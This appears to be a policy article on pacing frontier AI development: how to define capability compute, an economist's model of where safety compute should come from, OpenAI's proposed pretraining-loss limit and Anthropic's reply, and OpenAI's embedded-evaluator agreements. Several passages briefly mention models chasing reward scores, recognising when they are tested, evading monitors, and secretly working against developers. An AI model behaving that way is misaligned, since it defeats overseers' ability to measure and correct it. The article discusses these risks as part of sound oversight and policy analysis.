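Dean and Larsen define capability compute as any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the same work also improves safety. It includes compute used to run experiments on algorithms and data, generate or filter data, train more capable models, and run models inside the company to support any of these.

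The definition is broad because so much research improves both capability and safety. For example, training a model to check its own answers would help it solve more problems and make fewer false claims. If a lab classified projects by their purpose, a capability group could call this work honesty training and count it toward the safety share. Classifying projects by their effect prevents this, because the training makes the model more capable whatever the group calls it.

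But a safety group that proposed the same training would have to find compute within the capability limit. At 20 percent, it would be competing with the capability groups' highest priorities. Safety groups would be better off choosing work that helped no product, and they could then no longer win support from the rest of the company by arguing, as they often have, that their work also improves products.

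In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think it is much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to count harmless work as capability research. They want a definition that reasonable experts would usually apply the same way, and that still slows AI progress after companies reframe their projects to get around it. Activities that use little compute can go in either category, because they hardly change the total.

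They note that the simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it because a strict limit would then leave a lab with no compute for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. If their own definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest counting narrow safety work, narrow product development or both as capability work. That would make auditing easier but restrict some of the research a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

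If a project's label determines whether it can run, Powell's model of lobbying predicts that groups will put more effort into influencing whoever assigns the label. An outside auditor has less reason than an executive to please any group, but usually has to learn what a project does from the people who want it approved.

A minimum share of compute for customers would avoid much of the argument over what counts as safety research. If a law required a lab to use at least 80 percent of its compute to serve customers, its research could use no more than 20 percent in total, however the lab labelled its projects. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests an extreme version, in which companies use all their compute for inference, as one way to enforce a temporary pause. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, and considers it harder to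 tell safety research from capability research. But a high minimum for customers would leave less compute for both kinds of research, and the lab's executives would still decide how to divide it.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether any extra compute for safety research should come from a lab's product groups, which serve customers, or from its capability groups. He addresses this with a mathematical model of a single lab and a regulator. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

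The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50 percent of the lab's compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

If the regulator moves 10 percentage points of compute from customers to safety, customers keep 35 percent and no new capability is delayed. If the points come from capability research instead, its share falls from 50 to 40 percent. In Gan's baseline, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so progress slows by about 11 percent.

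Slower progress helps safety by giving researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to models at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can put its chips to other uses.

Gan's answer depends on how much compute customers gain when capability research ends. If they can use all the freed chips immediately, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and the other 5 percent stays with safety. Each month of delay then deprives them of a month with more than twice as much compute, so they lose less if the safety compute comes out of their current share and the research finishes on time. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose little from a delay, so some of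 the safety compute should come from capability research too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers' share after the research ends is 63.5 percent.

The baseline may not describe a real lab. Gan calculates that if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it becomes the less damaging place to take compute from, even when customers could use all the freed chips. The 2026 accounts of one frontier lab show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from those figures that the compute should come from the capability groups. Dean and Larsen's figure of 66 percent is also above Gan's threshold.

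The answer also depends on how much service the regulator asks customers to give up. The main comparisons let them lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If they can lose 34.5 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever happens after the finish, because customers by then have so little compute left that losing more hurts them badly.

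With the 11.5 percent budget, and customers supplying the extra safety compute mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) falls from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. Gan assumed the 75 and 25 percent figures rather than estimating them from data. The 51 and 14 percent figures also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI safer.

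The two results are more alike than they look. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

A fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent takes *H* from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25 to 14 percent takes it from 0.29 to 0.15. In both cases the extra safety compute cuts *H* by a little under half. If safety research is less productive than this assumes, the fall would be smaller, whatever the starting risk.

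The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, at the point where AI has just surpassed the best human experts. Many people who worry about losing control of AI would expect the danger to be greatest then. If some danger remained, customers would gain less from finishing early, and the case for taking compute from capability research would be stronger.

Gan's results on fixed rules are more encouraging for proposals like the one-third share. In the cases he tested, a regulator who fixed the shares before knowing how well safety research worked lost little by being unable to adjust them later. The exception was safety research that also advanced capability, an overlap that also makes projects hard to classify.

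### A limit on models instead of shares

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs limit how good their models become. Such a limit would not require anyone to sort research projects into categories. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing the limit partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

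OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity on its own internal code. A model has a log-perplexity of 0.69 if it typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 50 percent. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (37 percent) and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that OpenAI tried at about 0.76 (47 percent) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

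He wants developers to agree on a limit and commit to not crossing it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by replacing monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning. Capability researchers near the limit could not continue until safety researchers had met that standard, so they would have a reason to share their chips.

The limit could matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months instead of almost three years. The trend may be less sharp than it looks, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the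 philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before RL, which can make the model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The last column is a version of Epoch AI's capability index, where higher is better.

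| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

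He also warned that limiting pretraining might push labs towards more RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. Anthropic's larger models showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, so a limit that led labs to train smaller models with more RL could make alignment worse. Kaplan cautioned that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes these results harder to trust.

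His figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one. Pachocki wrote that the limits should use other measurements too, and listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure. He also admitted that labs use different test data, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A larger gap is that Pachocki named no first limit and no date, so OpenAI did not commit to anything that would stop a training run.

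Kaplan preferred a combination of testing finished models on capability benchmarks and on their ability to evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, placing auditors inside labs, and making labs wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic had already adopted a waiting period and invited in evaluators. Pachocki had chosen the metric OpenAI relies on most to judge its own pretraining. Each man argued for criteria his own organisation was well placed to meet, although both gave competitors useful information by publishing their data.

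### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Each of these rules requires someone with inside access to check a lab's figures. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Mowshowitz describes the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
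|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models |
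| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the task, evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. This is much more than outsiders usually get. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

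The terms are stricter for information from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an employee warned that a test had been rushed, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four is checking whether it follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

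Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat from the pledge, and said its structure made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why those talks were needed when Altman had promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. They had reason to resent OpenAI, which had ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. But the published terms support their main complaint, because they require auditors to get the company's confirmation before believing what staff tell them, which an ordinary employee would not have to do.

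OpenAI plans to give Transluce about eight more weeks of access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect decisions to release models. It also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader study of its monitoring. None of the announced assessments covers how OpenAI divides its compute, so none would check Chen's statement that 5 to 10 percent had moved to safety work. Anthropic plans to have its own evaluators monitor measures such as its compute shares. They could test the 6 percent figure if Anthropic also showed them how it had classified the projects.
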